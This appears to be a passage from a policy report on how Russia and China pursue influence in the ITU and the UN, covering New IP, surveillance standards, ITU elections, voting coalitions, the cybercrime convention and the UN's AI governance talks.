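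The name refers to the Internet Protocol (IP), the rules by which computers split data into packets, label each with an address and pass it from one network to the next. Huawei argued that the protocol was too old for holographic calls, remote surgery and self-driving vehicles, which need guaranteed speed. The proposal sketched a replacement, whose main differences were these:

| | Internet Protocol today | New IP |
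|---|---|---|
| Addresses | Fixed length; they identify a point on the network | Variable length; they could also identify a device, a service or a piece of content |
| Delivery | Routers forward each packet as well as they can, with no guarantee | A packet can carry a "contract", such as a maximum delay, which routers along the way carry out |
| Security | Mostly the job of the computers at each end | The network checks who is sending and can cut off a source of unwanted traffic |
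| Structure | One protocol joins all networks | Several kinds of network connect to each other through gateways |

Each of these changes moves information and decisions from users' computers into the network. Today a router needs little more than a packet's destination to forward it. Under New IP, the operator could know more about what a packet was for and who had sent it, and could treat it accordingly. In a country where the state owns the operators, the functions that protect against an attack would also help the government cut off a person or a service. Huawei replied that it was doing open technical research. No document states that surveillance was a purpose, and the published papers were too vague to show how the design would have handled identity, so the concern about surveillance rests on what the design would have permitted.

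The engineers answered mainly on technical grounds. In a formal reply to the ITU in March 2020, the IETF's leaders wrote that they saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs Huawei described, and warned that a second set of protocols designed from the top down would duplicate work and make networks less able to communicate with each other. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, objected too, as did Hascall Sharp and Olaf Kolkman in an Internet Society paper. Critics asked why Huawei, whose own engineers take part in the IETF, had not raised the problems there instead of proposing a wholesale replacement at the ITU.

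The ITU's study groups, which draft its standards, work by consensus, and Western governments and companies would not agree to New IP, so it never became an ITU standard. Researchers who follow standards bodies have since found some of its ideas in Chinese proposals under other names, such as "future vertical communication networks". Even if the ITU had approved New IP, operators and equipment makers would have needed persuading to replace working systems at great expense. The risk of adoption was greater in countries building new networks with Chinese equipment and loans, where a single supplier can choose the design.

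### Standards for surveillance

Chinese companies had more success with standards for cameras and facial recognition. The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the firms proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. The ITU had approved some of their earlier proposals.

Getting a technical standard through the ITU is fairly easy if nobody objects. A company that pays for membership submits a draft to a study group. Once the group consents to the text, the ITU circulates it for four weeks, and if no member comments, the draft becomes a Recommendation. Western companies did little to compete over video surveillance standards at the ITU because they do most of their standards work elsewhere, and few human rights specialists attend. Chinese firms could therefore decide, largely among themselves,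 what a video surveillance system should be able to do.

The effect of these standards depends on who uses them. ITU standards are voluntary, and camera makers rely heavily on specifications from ONVIF, an industry forum, to make their equipment work together. Governments were also buying Chinese cameras before the ITU standards existed. But some developing countries write ITU standards into their regulations and purchasing rules, and world trade law encourages governments to base technical rules on international standards. A Chinese supplier whose product meets the standard then has an advantage in tenders. Chinese firms shaped the ITU's surveillance standards considerably, but it is much harder to show that the standards spread surveillance.

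Comparing the camera standards with New IP helps show where influence comes from. The people whose work New IP threatened were following it closely and stopped it, whereas the camera standards mainly affected the people being filmed, who had no delegate in the meetings.

### The contests for office

Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer who had worked at the ITU since the 1980s, was its secretary-general from 2015 to 2022. He won both elections unopposed. American officials complained that he used the post to promote China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In 2019 he publicly defended Huawei, arguing that governments should not exclude it without evidence of wrongdoing.

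Still, the secretary-general manages the staff and has no vote on treaties or standards. New IP failed while Zhao was in office. The surveillance standards passed because companies wrote them and nobody opposed them, which could have happened under any secretary-general.

In June 2021 Russia and China jointly declared that they wanted a bigger role for the ITU in governing the internet and more posts for their nationals in its governing bodies. Russia then nominated Rashid Ismailov, a former deputy communications minister, to succeed Zhao. His opponent was Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who ran the ITU's development work. The vote took place in Bucharest in September 2022, seven months after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. Bogdan-Martin won 139 of the 172 votes cast, according to the ITU, and Ismailov won 25.

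Russia also lost its place on the Radio Regulations Board and on the ITU Council, which runs the agency between conferences held every four years. It had sat on the Council since 1947, first as the Soviet Union. Leonid Konik, editor of the Russian trade publication ComNews, wrote in *Agony in Doha* (2026) that this was its first absence in 75 years.

The Board has twelve members and hears complaints about interference with radio and satellite signals. The ITU had already upheld complaints about Russian interference, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua, so a Russian member would have joined a body that hears complaints about his own government. Ukraine also blocked Russian candidates for leading posts in the ITU's study groups in 2024.

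Russia tried to recover both seats at the next conference, in Doha in November 2026. A Russian association of telecommunications companies had asked Putin a month earlier to step up the campaign, as ComNews reported, and accused the digital ministry of neglecting international work, which the ministry denied. Konik counted about a thousand delegates at Russia's lunch reception. The votes fell well short, and these were the results that matter here:

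| Contest | Seats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-general | 1 | Bogdan-Martin, unopposed, 164 of 173 votes |
| Radio Regulations Board, Eastern Europe and Northern Asia | 2 | Azerbaijan 111, Kazakhstan 70; Russia 58, not elected |
| Council, same region | 5 | Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland and Romania; Russia 72, not elected |

Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* gives the figure for the secretary-general. The figure for the Board comes from a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026), and the figure for the Council comes from EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026). Russia's next chance to win a seat is in 2030.

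China won seats on both bodies. Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, which beat Russia to the Board, are autocracies that sponsored Russia's cybercrime resolution in 2019, so members were not rejecting authoritarian states in general. The most likely reason for Russia's defeat is the war in Ukraine, which would also explain why Russia failed to win a seat on the UN Human Rights Council in 2023 and on the board of the World Health Organization in 2025. One UN diplomat told Reuters that Russia's chances are improving because some governments want to restore trade and security ties and hesitate to oppose it openly.

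The ITU elects by secret ballot, so governments could vote against Russia in Doha without doing so openly. Their votes are therefore a fairly reliable measure of how they regard Russia as a candidate. They are a poor measure of support for its ideas, because a state could reject the Russian candidate and still want the ITU to have more say over the internet.

Fiona Alexander, who managed the end of US oversight of ICANN as an American official, argues in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026) that the elections leave democracies in control of the ITU's leadership and that open battles over internet governance seem to be fading. Four of the five top officials come from democracies (the United States, Japan, France and Estonia), but the deputy secretary-general comes from Bahrain, a monarchy. Alexander published this a week before the conference ended, while delegates were still negotiating the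 internet resolutions.

### What Doha decided, and what is not public

Delegates in Doha had to decide whether to reopen the treaty that split them in 2012. The last expert group had sent them three options, according to the RCC, an organisation of post-Soviet communications administrations:

- suspend the discussion until members agree on whether to revise the treaty at all
- reconvene the expert group to look for agreement
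- call a new world conference that could revise, simplify or cancel the rules

Russia, Belarus and their neighbours had pressed for further steps towards revising the treaty, with Ghana's formal support. China and South Africa submitted a joint paper on how to run the review. The United States and a group of European states argued that the treaty had little relevance left. On 7 November, two days before the conference opened, African governments filed an amendment to Resolution 146, which governs the review, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The Internet Society opposed a new conference because it feared a repeat of Dubai.

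The public record does not show whether the ITU will hold a new treaty conference or whether it changed its internet resolutions. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported on 28 November that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how delegates had resolved these proposals, and that only authorised users can read the provisional Final Acts, the official record of what delegates adopted.

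Indirect evidence suggests that Doha avoided an open split. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 (88 per cent) signed the Final Acts, compared with 62 per cent in Dubai. The chair, a Qatari regulator, described the decisions as consensus. The 21 states that did not sign may not have objected, because delegations sometimes go home early or lack the authority to sign. A conference can also reach consensus by postponing the hard question, as ITU members have done with this treaty at every such conference since 2014.

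Delegates agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI, according to Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the agency's work. The published priorities include nothing on limiting or testing the most capable systems, but they give Chinese and Western companies another set of standards to write, under the same procedure that produced the camera standards.

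The ITU could also take up AI through the treaty. Some members of the expert group said a revised text should cover AI, along with cybersecurity, satellite services and data protection. Others replied that a treaty is too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. If governments agreed in Doha to hold a new conference, they could use it to propose binding rules on AI, and a majority could adopt them over objections, as one did with the African amendment in 2012.

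## Why do other governments vote with Russia and China, and when do they stop?

A small group of governments shares Russia's and China's views on controlling information. Many more vote with them for other reasons, but fewer do so as the question gets closer to those views. In the cybercrime talks, 79 governments voted to start writing a treaty, 42 voted against requiring a two-thirds majority to decide its contents, and 23 voted to delete a paragraph on human rights.

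Governments rarely explain their votes in public, and one vote can have several motives. Researchers therefore infer motives from voting records, what delegates said in debates and, in one case, an experiment with diplomats.

### A shared wish to control information

The committed group formed in regional organisations. Flonk (2021), in *Emerging illiberal norms*, found that Russia and China built regional coalitions for rules on online content before taking those rules to global bodies, and that they adapted their approach to how far a government already accepted them. Consistent with this order, the SCO governments signed their agreement on information security in 2009, and four of them proposed the code of conduct to the UN in 2011.

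Many other governments also control content. According to Flonk's doctoral dissertation, *Content control contestations*, democracies do so mainly where security is at stake. Hulvey and Simmons (2025) found in *Borders in Cyberspace* that the governments that remove content, block websites and control how internet traffic enters the country tend to be those most concerned with controlling their physical borders. Such a government may agree with Russia that states should police terrorist material but not want to criminalise dissent.

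Hulvey (2023), in *Polarizing the United Nations*, examined which governments voted in 2018 to create Russia's open-ended working group. Support was more likely from governments that usually vote differently from the United States, are less democratic, or allow less freedom online. The finding on online freedom covers only 61 countries, and the vote was partly about the group's open format.

### Counting the swing states

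*The Digital Deciders* (Morgus, Wollbright and Sherman, 2018) is named after governments that had not settled on either an open or a state-controlled internet. It predicts that events inside these countries will matter at least as much as diplomacy. The grouping fitted how the open and controlled camps voted on cybercrime in November 2018. New America found that nearly every state in the controlled camp voted yes, while the open camp voted no. The report is now mainly of historical interest because it came out before the cybercrime talks and the full invasion of Ukraine.

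Hulvey (2022), in *Cyber Sovereignty*, measured the middle more directly, using the ITU treaty of 2012. She divided governments into thirds by how far their UN votes usually were from those of the United States, then counted who signed:

| Group | Signed | Did not sign | Share that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest from the United States ("statist") | 47 | 2 | 96% |
| Middle ("independent") | 35 | 9 | 80% |
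| Closest to the United States ("liberal") | 7 | 42 | 14% |

The middle group, which includes Rwanda, Mozambique and Ethiopia, gave the treaty its majority. Without that group, 54 of the 144 eligible states would have signed.

The labels are rough. The "liberal" third includes Russia, because the measure covers votes on every UN subject and Russia was not among the states furthest from Washington that year. South Korea, an American ally, also signed.

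Hulvey then tested several possible motives together. Governments further from the United States were more likely to sign, and so were members of the G77. It made little or no difference whether a government depended on exports to China, had a defence agreement with the United States, relied on Google for police evidence, was exposed to foreign disinformation or lacked skilled staff. Richer governments were more likely to sign than otherwise similar poorer ones, which counts against the idea that governments signed mainly to get help from the ITU.

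### Rules written without them

The 2012 debate on the treaty's preamble shows the reasons many signatories gave for their position. The United States wanted the preamble to mention human rights obligations. China replied that the text should also cover the rights of states, including access to telecommunications, and African governments took up the idea. Togo's delegate asked what purpose the treaty would serve if it did not recognise the rights of states. Botswana's delegate said that a government needs access to international services before it can offer its citizens online education or health care.

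Hulvey concludes that China's appeal to sovereignty won these governments over. But every delegation heard the same speeches, so she cannot compare governments that heard the appeal with governments that did not. Countries under American sanctions also had their own reason to want guaranteed access. The debate better supports the narrower claim that African delegates defended the amendment as fair treatment for poorer countries and did not ask for a right to censor.

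Russia and China can appeal to this grievance because they also talk about equality among states. Daniëlle Flonk and Maria Debre argue that autocracies use the language of multilateralism to weaken existing norms from within and to exclude non-state actors (Hitotsubashi Institute for Advanced Study, *Hollow Multilateralism*, 2026). A government that has long felt shut out may take this language as a promise of an equal seat, and may care little that companies and campaigners would lose theirs.

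### Voting as a bloc

Members of the G77 and the African Group often agree a position in advance, which saves work for small diplomatic missions that cannot follow every subject on the UN's agenda. The 2018 vote on Russia's working group split largely by region, according to APC, a network of digital rights organisations. Western countries voted against, Eastern Europe was divided, and most of Africa, Asia and Latin America voted in favour. But neighbouring governments often want the same thing, so this pattern does not prove that they were following a group position.

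A bloc position is probably strongest when one delegation speaks for all its members. When Egypt presented the African Group's position on observers in January 2026, governments with no strong view added weight to it by staying silent. In a recorded vote or at a signing ceremony, each government has to act for itself, and blocs divide. Kenya did not sign the 2012 treaty that African governments had amended, and Madagascar and Nigeria voted for the two-thirds rule in 2021.

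### A cybercrime treaty that works

Caribbean governments supported the cybercrime treaty for reasons that had little to do with Russia's. Speaking for 14 of them at the first negotiating session, in February 2022, Jamaica's ambassador Wallace (2022) asked for a procedure for requesting evidence from countries with which they had no treaty, including rules on who pays. He proposed a fund to build countries' capacity to respond to cybercrime, and asked for help so that small states could participate fully in the talks. He also wanted the treaty to respect both state sovereignty and human rights, which other delegations often treated as conflicting.

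These aims explain how Jamaica could sponsor Russia's resolution in 2019 and then help finish a text that left out most of the crimes Russia wanted. Wallace said afterwards that the talks had "profited greatly" from the Caribbean group's work (Stabroek News, *Jamaica and other UN members approve first treaty targeting cybercrimes*, 2024). The Pacific islands, whose unity the chair also praised, had similar needs. Small states wanted help with cases like Kiribati's lost ship payment.

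Bannelier and Lostri (2024), in *Is Anyone Happy With the UN Cybercrime Convention?*, call such governments "middle countries". These governments saw the UN talks as a way to get police cooperation, training and technical assistance that the Budapest Convention had not given them. They did not need a treaty against extremism to get any of this. A wide list of vaguely defined crimes could have hurt them, because they would have to answer other countries' requests as well as send their own. That may be why Ghana, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire resisted Russia's attempt to narrow the grounds for refusing requests, and why Costa Rica wanted those grounds to include political offences.

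The same practical interest helped the older Budapest Convention, which had 68 parties in January 2023. By May 2026, 83 countries had signed up. Pavlova and colleagues argue that once the UN talks were under way, governments could join the convention without appearing to take the West's side against a UN treaty.

Developing countries wanted different outcomes. At the closing session, many delegations praised the convention's provisions on training and technical assistance. But Burkina Faso was unhappy with the title and the result on the human rights paragraph, according to Digital Watch.

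### Chinese loans and equipment

China made more than $2.2 trillion in overseas loans and grants between 2000 and 2023, to rich countries as well as poor ones, according to EBA (2026), a Swedish government committee that evaluates aid. Some of this money probably affected diplomacy, but researchers who have studied UN votes disagree about whether it influenced them.

Ren and Wagner (2022) found in *Hidden Strings Attached?* that commercially oriented aid, which makes up most of China's aid, brought recipients' foreign policy closer to China's, but only under certain conditions.

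*Chinese Official Lending and Bilateral Political Alignment* compares Chinese loans to African governments from 2000 to 2020 with how often each government voted like China. Loans slightly reduced this alignment, while trade and investment seem to have increased it. A related paper, *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment*, found that in African countries at high risk of a debt crisis, higher interest rates reduced alignment and longer repayment periods increased it. Repaying expensive loans may weaken political ties that trade helps to maintain.

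Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because China may lend more to governments that already agree with it. The African lending study tries to isolate lending that does not depend on this agreement by using a second variable, each country's stock of Chinese debt relative to its economy. But that stock consists of earlier Chinese loans, which agreement may also have influenced, so the method may not remove the problem.

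These studies also cover votes on every subject, but most General Assembly votes matter little to any particular lender or donor. The US State Department, for example, marked only 14 of 99 votes as important in 2016, according to the Center for Global Development's *Linking US Foreign Aid to UN Votes*. A study that counts all votes equally can miss pressure on the few that matter.

Hulvey's two papers look at internet decisions, but their results differ. In 2012, governments with more Chinese digital projects were more likely to sign the ITU treaty. In 2018, the number of projects made no significant difference to the vote on the working group. Being near a Belt and Road route increased support in three of the four versions of the analysis, and poorer governments were more likely to vote yes. Trade and investment agreements with China had no clear effect. The 2012 result is weaker because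 China announced the Belt and Road only in 2013, so some of the projects probably came after governments had signed the treaty.

The evidence supports a modest link between Chinese money and votes on digital issues, but not the claim that China buys its majorities. Nobody has shown that a government changed its vote on an internet resolution because of a loan or a network contract.

### Voting for both sides

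In 2018 the General Assembly adopted both the Russian and the American text, and it faced a similar choice in 2023, when governments were discussing what should replace the working group. Russia and China had 17 other sponsors for their resolution, while a rival text led by France had 48 co-sponsors. ICT4Peace (2023) reported that Indonesia's delegate was uneasy about these "competing resolutions". The committee kept one disputed paragraph in the preamble of the Russian text by 106 votes to 51, with 9 abstentions, according to the United Nations record, so most governments that voted for it had not sponsored the resolution. Most members supported both texts, even though the two contradicted each other in places, as Pavlova and colleagues note.

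Some of these governments may not have cared much about the subject. Others may have wanted both processes, or wanted to avoid offending either sponsor. We cannot distinguish these motives from the votes alone, but the votes show that supporting a Russian text often does not mean opposing the Western one.

Voting to open treaty talks takes almost no effort, but the negotiation that follows takes a lot of staff time. Small countries had to send people to the cybercrime and cybersecurity talks at the same time. Some had to take officials away from the investigations that the cybercrime treaty was meant to help. Pavlova and colleagues think fatigue contributed more to the final agreement on cybercrime than real convergence of views did. They expect the memory of those talks to make some governments less willing to start another treaty, though that memory may fade.

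### When the sponsor's name costs support

Hulvey's experiment is the only direct test of whether governments respond to a proposal's content or to the country proposing it. She used LinkedIn advertisements to recruit 212 diplomats, 141 from democracies and 71 from authoritarian states. Each read a short proposal for a new legal instrument on information and communications technologies. Some versions named China as the proposer, some listed goals on sovereignty taken from Chinese policy papers, some did both, and the control version did neither. The diplomats rated their support for the proposal and their willingness to encourage others to back it.

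The goals on sovereignty reduced support among officials from democracies by only about four percentage points, which could be due to chance. Naming China reduced it by 22 points, whether or not the text mentioned sovereignty. Among officials from authoritarian states, naming China made no significant difference.

The sample was a small group of volunteers, and Hulvey's cut-offs for democracies and autocracies exclude the mixed regimes in between, which include many swing states. The experiment also tested only the effect of China's name, not Russia's. Still, the size of the gap suggests that many democracies would accept wording on sovereignty from another government that they would reject from China. The access amendment of 2012, which African governments proposed, is consistent with this.

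A sponsor's bad reputation can also lose it support among non-democracies. Russia's loss to Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan in the ITU elections suggests this, although those votes were on candidates, not a treaty.

### India and the limits of two camps

India's government can order websites blocked, and state authorities often shut down mobile internet during unrest. Indian voters can remove their government, but V-Dem rates the country as an electoral autocracy. India therefore does not fit an account in which democracies defend an open internet and autocracies attack it.

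India's diplomatic record is mixed. It refused to sign the 2012 ITU treaty, sponsored Russia's cybercrime resolution in 2019, and voted with Britain in 2021 to stop a single government from excluding observers. In 2024 it voted with Iran and Russia to delete the UN cybercrime convention's paragraph against using the convention to suppress rights. By July 2026 it had not signed the convention.

Indian commentators also disagree with one another. The Vivekananda International Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, said Russia's working group of all states was, on the face of it, a "laudable step". In an article for ORF Middle East, part of another Indian think tank, Makhija and Roy see Russia's and China's proposals to cover a wider range of crimes as part of an erosion of liberal norms. They name Indonesia, Mexico, Singapore and South Africa as the swing states whose support mattered in the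 end.

A government like India's can want an equal seat, strong powers at home and protection from foreign interference without wanting Russia to write the rules. Its vote is therefore easier to predict from the particular question than from its type of government. India has supported both a UN process and access for outsiders to the talks, but it has sided with the governments that want fewer treaty limits on what the state can do.

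### Have American withdrawals moved votes?

Since January 2025 the United States has cut foreign aid sharply and announced that it would leave UN bodies including the World Health Organization and UNESCO. If American money and leadership had kept governments from voting with Russia and China, some of those governments should have started doing so by now.

Voting data for 2025 show little sign of other countries moving towards China. Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* (2026) compares countries' votes on recurring resolutions and finds that 104 countries changed no votes and most of the others changed one or two. The United States changed its vote on 12, compared with four in 2018 and three in 2019. Simple counts of matching votes make other countries appear to have moved towards China mostly because the United States moved away from them.

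These data cover one year and every subject, and governments tend to have fixed positions on resolutions that come back each year. They may behave differently on new proposals. The two main digital agreements of 2025, on the Global Mechanism and WSIS+20, were adopted by consensus, so neither has a recorded vote to compare with the 2019 vote.

Votes on Ukraine seem to point the other way. *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026), a report by the Dutch think tank Clingendael, finds that support for pro-Ukrainian resolutions fell from 141 states just after the invasion to 79 in December 2025. The report describes the fall as gradual and finds various reasons for it, so American policy since 2025 can explain only part of it. The votes are also evidence about how willing governments are to oppose Russia, not about their views on the internet.

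Aid could still affect votes more slowly. In *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, Kamanga (2025) found that, among 93 developing countries, those voting more often with the United States received larger aid commitments from rich donors. If governments vote that way partly to attract aid, they have less reason to do so as the aid disappears. But this is a correlation, and donors may prefer governments that already agree with them.

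*Shifting political influence*, a paper on UN voting during debt crises, suggests that Western donors could regain some influence over countries in default because Chinese bailouts carry high interest rates and do not write down debt. This effect would probably be short-lived.

The United States could also lose its vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions cannot vote in the General Assembly. CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* estimates that an 83 per cent cut to the American budget for international organisations could cause this after three years.

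The clearest effect so far is on the cybercrime convention. Pavlova and colleagues report that the United States has ended funding for several programmes that train other countries in cybersecurity, and that it will provide neither money nor experts for the convention. Other donors have not filled the gap. Private foundations could not, because they spent only $11 billion on foreign aid in 2023, while governments spent $230 billion.

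Russia and China could offer the training instead and gain goodwill for their next proposals. But they cannot supply the electronic evidence, because most of it is held in the United States and a few allied countries. Pavlova and colleagues expect the convention's supporters to be less enthusiastic when Russia asks for a treaty on information security if the convention has brought them neither training nor evidence.

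## What are Russia and China doing in the talks on civilian AI?

Russia and China have taken separate routes in the talks on civilian AI. Russia is working through General Assembly resolutions, as it did on cybercrime, and in November 2026 it won a committee vote on AI by 79 to 57. China won consensus for an AI resolution in 2024, and in July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai. Neither country's efforts would limit the most capable AI systems. The United States, which leads in AI, objects more strongly than either country to a UN role in governing the technology.

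### What the UN panel and Dialogue may do

The General Assembly created the UN's two AI bodies in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. Governments had promised both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a nonbinding UN agreement on digital policy.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research on non-military AI and publish one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The resolution gives the panel no power to inspect companies, demand their data or test their models.

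The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes its purpose as discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices. It cannot adopt rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue may meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, unless governments renew it. Whoever writes the next Assembly resolution on the subject can therefore influence what the Dialogue becomes.

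The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian expert in AI regulation and ethics (WTOP, *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering are the two Chinese members. These three seats do not give Russia and China control of the panel's reports. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

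### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group in the consultations beforehand to give first place to capacity building, meaning training, equipment and money for states that lack technical means. Most other groups ranked safety first. So Russia and China would find governments receptive to a development agenda even if they had done nothing to create that interest.

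The meeting produced only a summary by the co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement. Its most substantial document was the panel's first report, in which the experts found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. They also found that the length of software task AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

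According to a United Nations transcript, one speaker in Geneva cited another of the panel's findings, that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, play no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. The speaker argued against an agreement that assumes every country has modern networks and computing power. In 2024, Africa attracted 3 per cent of global investment in data centres.

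Russia's delegation spoke about sovereign equality, open-source models, national legal frameworks and non-discriminatory access to AI development, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2*. The delegation also said Russia belongs to a "Friends of AI" group alongside Zambia. This is probably the group on AI capacity building that China and Zambia launched at the UN in December 2024.

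Experts who discussed the Dialogue with Tanner and colleagues later that month were moderately positive about it. Several thought it gave governments of the Global South their first real opportunity to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what it would lead to.

### Why the United States objects

The United States objects more to the idea of UN governance than to anything the panel has published. On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He had told the Council a year earlier that the United States rejected any attempt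 by international bodies to take central control of AI.

The Trump administration takes a similar view at home. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The administration is therefore unlikely to accept licensing by the UN, especially because a UN rule on the largest models would fall mostly on American companies.

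The United States makes international agreements on AI with partners it chooses. It leads Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories coordinate supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. In June it and 34 other countries signed a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow American deal with China on AI incidents, so Washington will discuss some risks with its main rival even though it refuses to discuss governance in talks that include all countries.

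This refusal leaves the UN process to others. An adviser from the White House science office represented the United States at the Geneva meeting. When the United States voted against the panel's members, only Paraguay joined it. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

### The Russian resolution

Russia presented AI as a development issue by submitting its draft to the Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. It had sent its information security resolutions to the committee on disarmament and its cybercrime resolution to the one on human rights and crime.

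The draft supports the panel and the Dialogue and reviews their first year. RAPSI gives the fullest account of it, based on remarks by Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN. The text affirms the UN's central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI. It also stresses technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, and the need to narrow digital divides and strengthen "digital sovereignty". Russia's UN mission called the draft the first text to bring these points together with majority support.

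The Russian newspaper Kommersant adds that the draft has 13 points and leaves out military uses of AI. One point commits states to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Almost the same sentence appears in a resolution that the United States sponsored in March 2024 and the Assembly adopted by consensus. Kommersant names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors of the draft. All but Burkina Faso also sponsored the 2019 cybercrime resolution, which had 47 sponsors. China sponsored the 2019 resolution but is not on Kommersant's list.

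Chumakov said Russia had removed the most contentious provisions during the talks. By his account, critics had accused it of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Several delegations repeated these complaints when they explained their votes, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports:

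| Delegation | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union (Ireland speaking) | Against | It departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks on it |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
| United Kingdom | Objected | The text lacks consensus |
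| Mexico | For | But states should respect the mandates the Assembly gave the panel and Dialogue |
| Cuba | Spoke in support | Developing countries need a real role in creating AI and setting its rules |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured money for poorer countries to take part in the second Dialogue |

The separate process that worries the EU is probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027.

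After the vote, Chumakov told Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that Western countries had used pretexts to delay decisions, especially on technology sharing and development assistance (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). The objections in the table do not support him, because none of them is about aid. But he may be partly right, since delegates often give procedural reasons for opposing something they dislike in substance, and rich countries have resisted commitments on technology transfer for decades.

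### Counting the vote

The committee voted on the evening of 24 November in New York, already the 25th in Moscow. All accounts give 79 votes in favour and 57 against. RAPSI, Sputnik and Kommersant, which all rely on Chumakov, give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes, which relies on the UN's press release, gives 47.

The UN's figure of 47 abstentions is almost certainly correct. It means 183 states took part in the vote, in line with the 183 that voted on the sand and dust storms draft and the 184 that voted on the international trade draft at the same meeting. With 42 abstentions, five states would have skipped this vote but taken part in the others.

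The press accounts name too few voters for a state-by-state comparison with 2019, but the totals can be set side by side:

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime treaty, committee, November 2019 | 88 | 58 | 34 | 180 |
| Cybercrime treaty, full Assembly, December 2019 | 79 | 60 | 33 | 172 |
| AI resolution, committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 183 |

Russia's side received nine fewer votes on the AI resolution than in the 2019 committee vote, which is the right comparison, so the two totals of 79 should not be read as the same bloc voting again. The opposition hardly changed, and abstentions rose by 13. Support fell even though the AI resolution asked for much less than a treaty. Under a two-thirds rule, the resolution would have fallen 12 votes short.

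The named opponents are mostly the Western governments and allies that opposed Russia in 2019. Zambia, which Russia had mentioned as a partner in July, abstained in November because nobody had guaranteed the money for poor countries to attend the next Dialogue. Its objection was about travel and staff costs rather than Russian doctrine, and a government that paid those costs might have won its vote.

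The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. The draft needs only a simple majority there and passed in committee by 22 votes, so it is unlikely to be defeated, even if support falls between the two votes as it did in 2019.

### China's initiative and its organisation

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Parts of it could appear in a Western statement on AI safety, such as its calls for human control of AI and risk-based testing. Other parts come from China's internet policy. The initiative says that governments should respect each other's sovereignty and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's social system. That wording is close to the code of conduct that China and Russia proposed in 2011. The initiative also supports a UN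 institution to govern AI and opposes technology monopolies and unilateral sanctions, an obvious reference to American export controls on chips.

China then made offers based on this position. Its 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building passed without a vote. That September its foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised ten training workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

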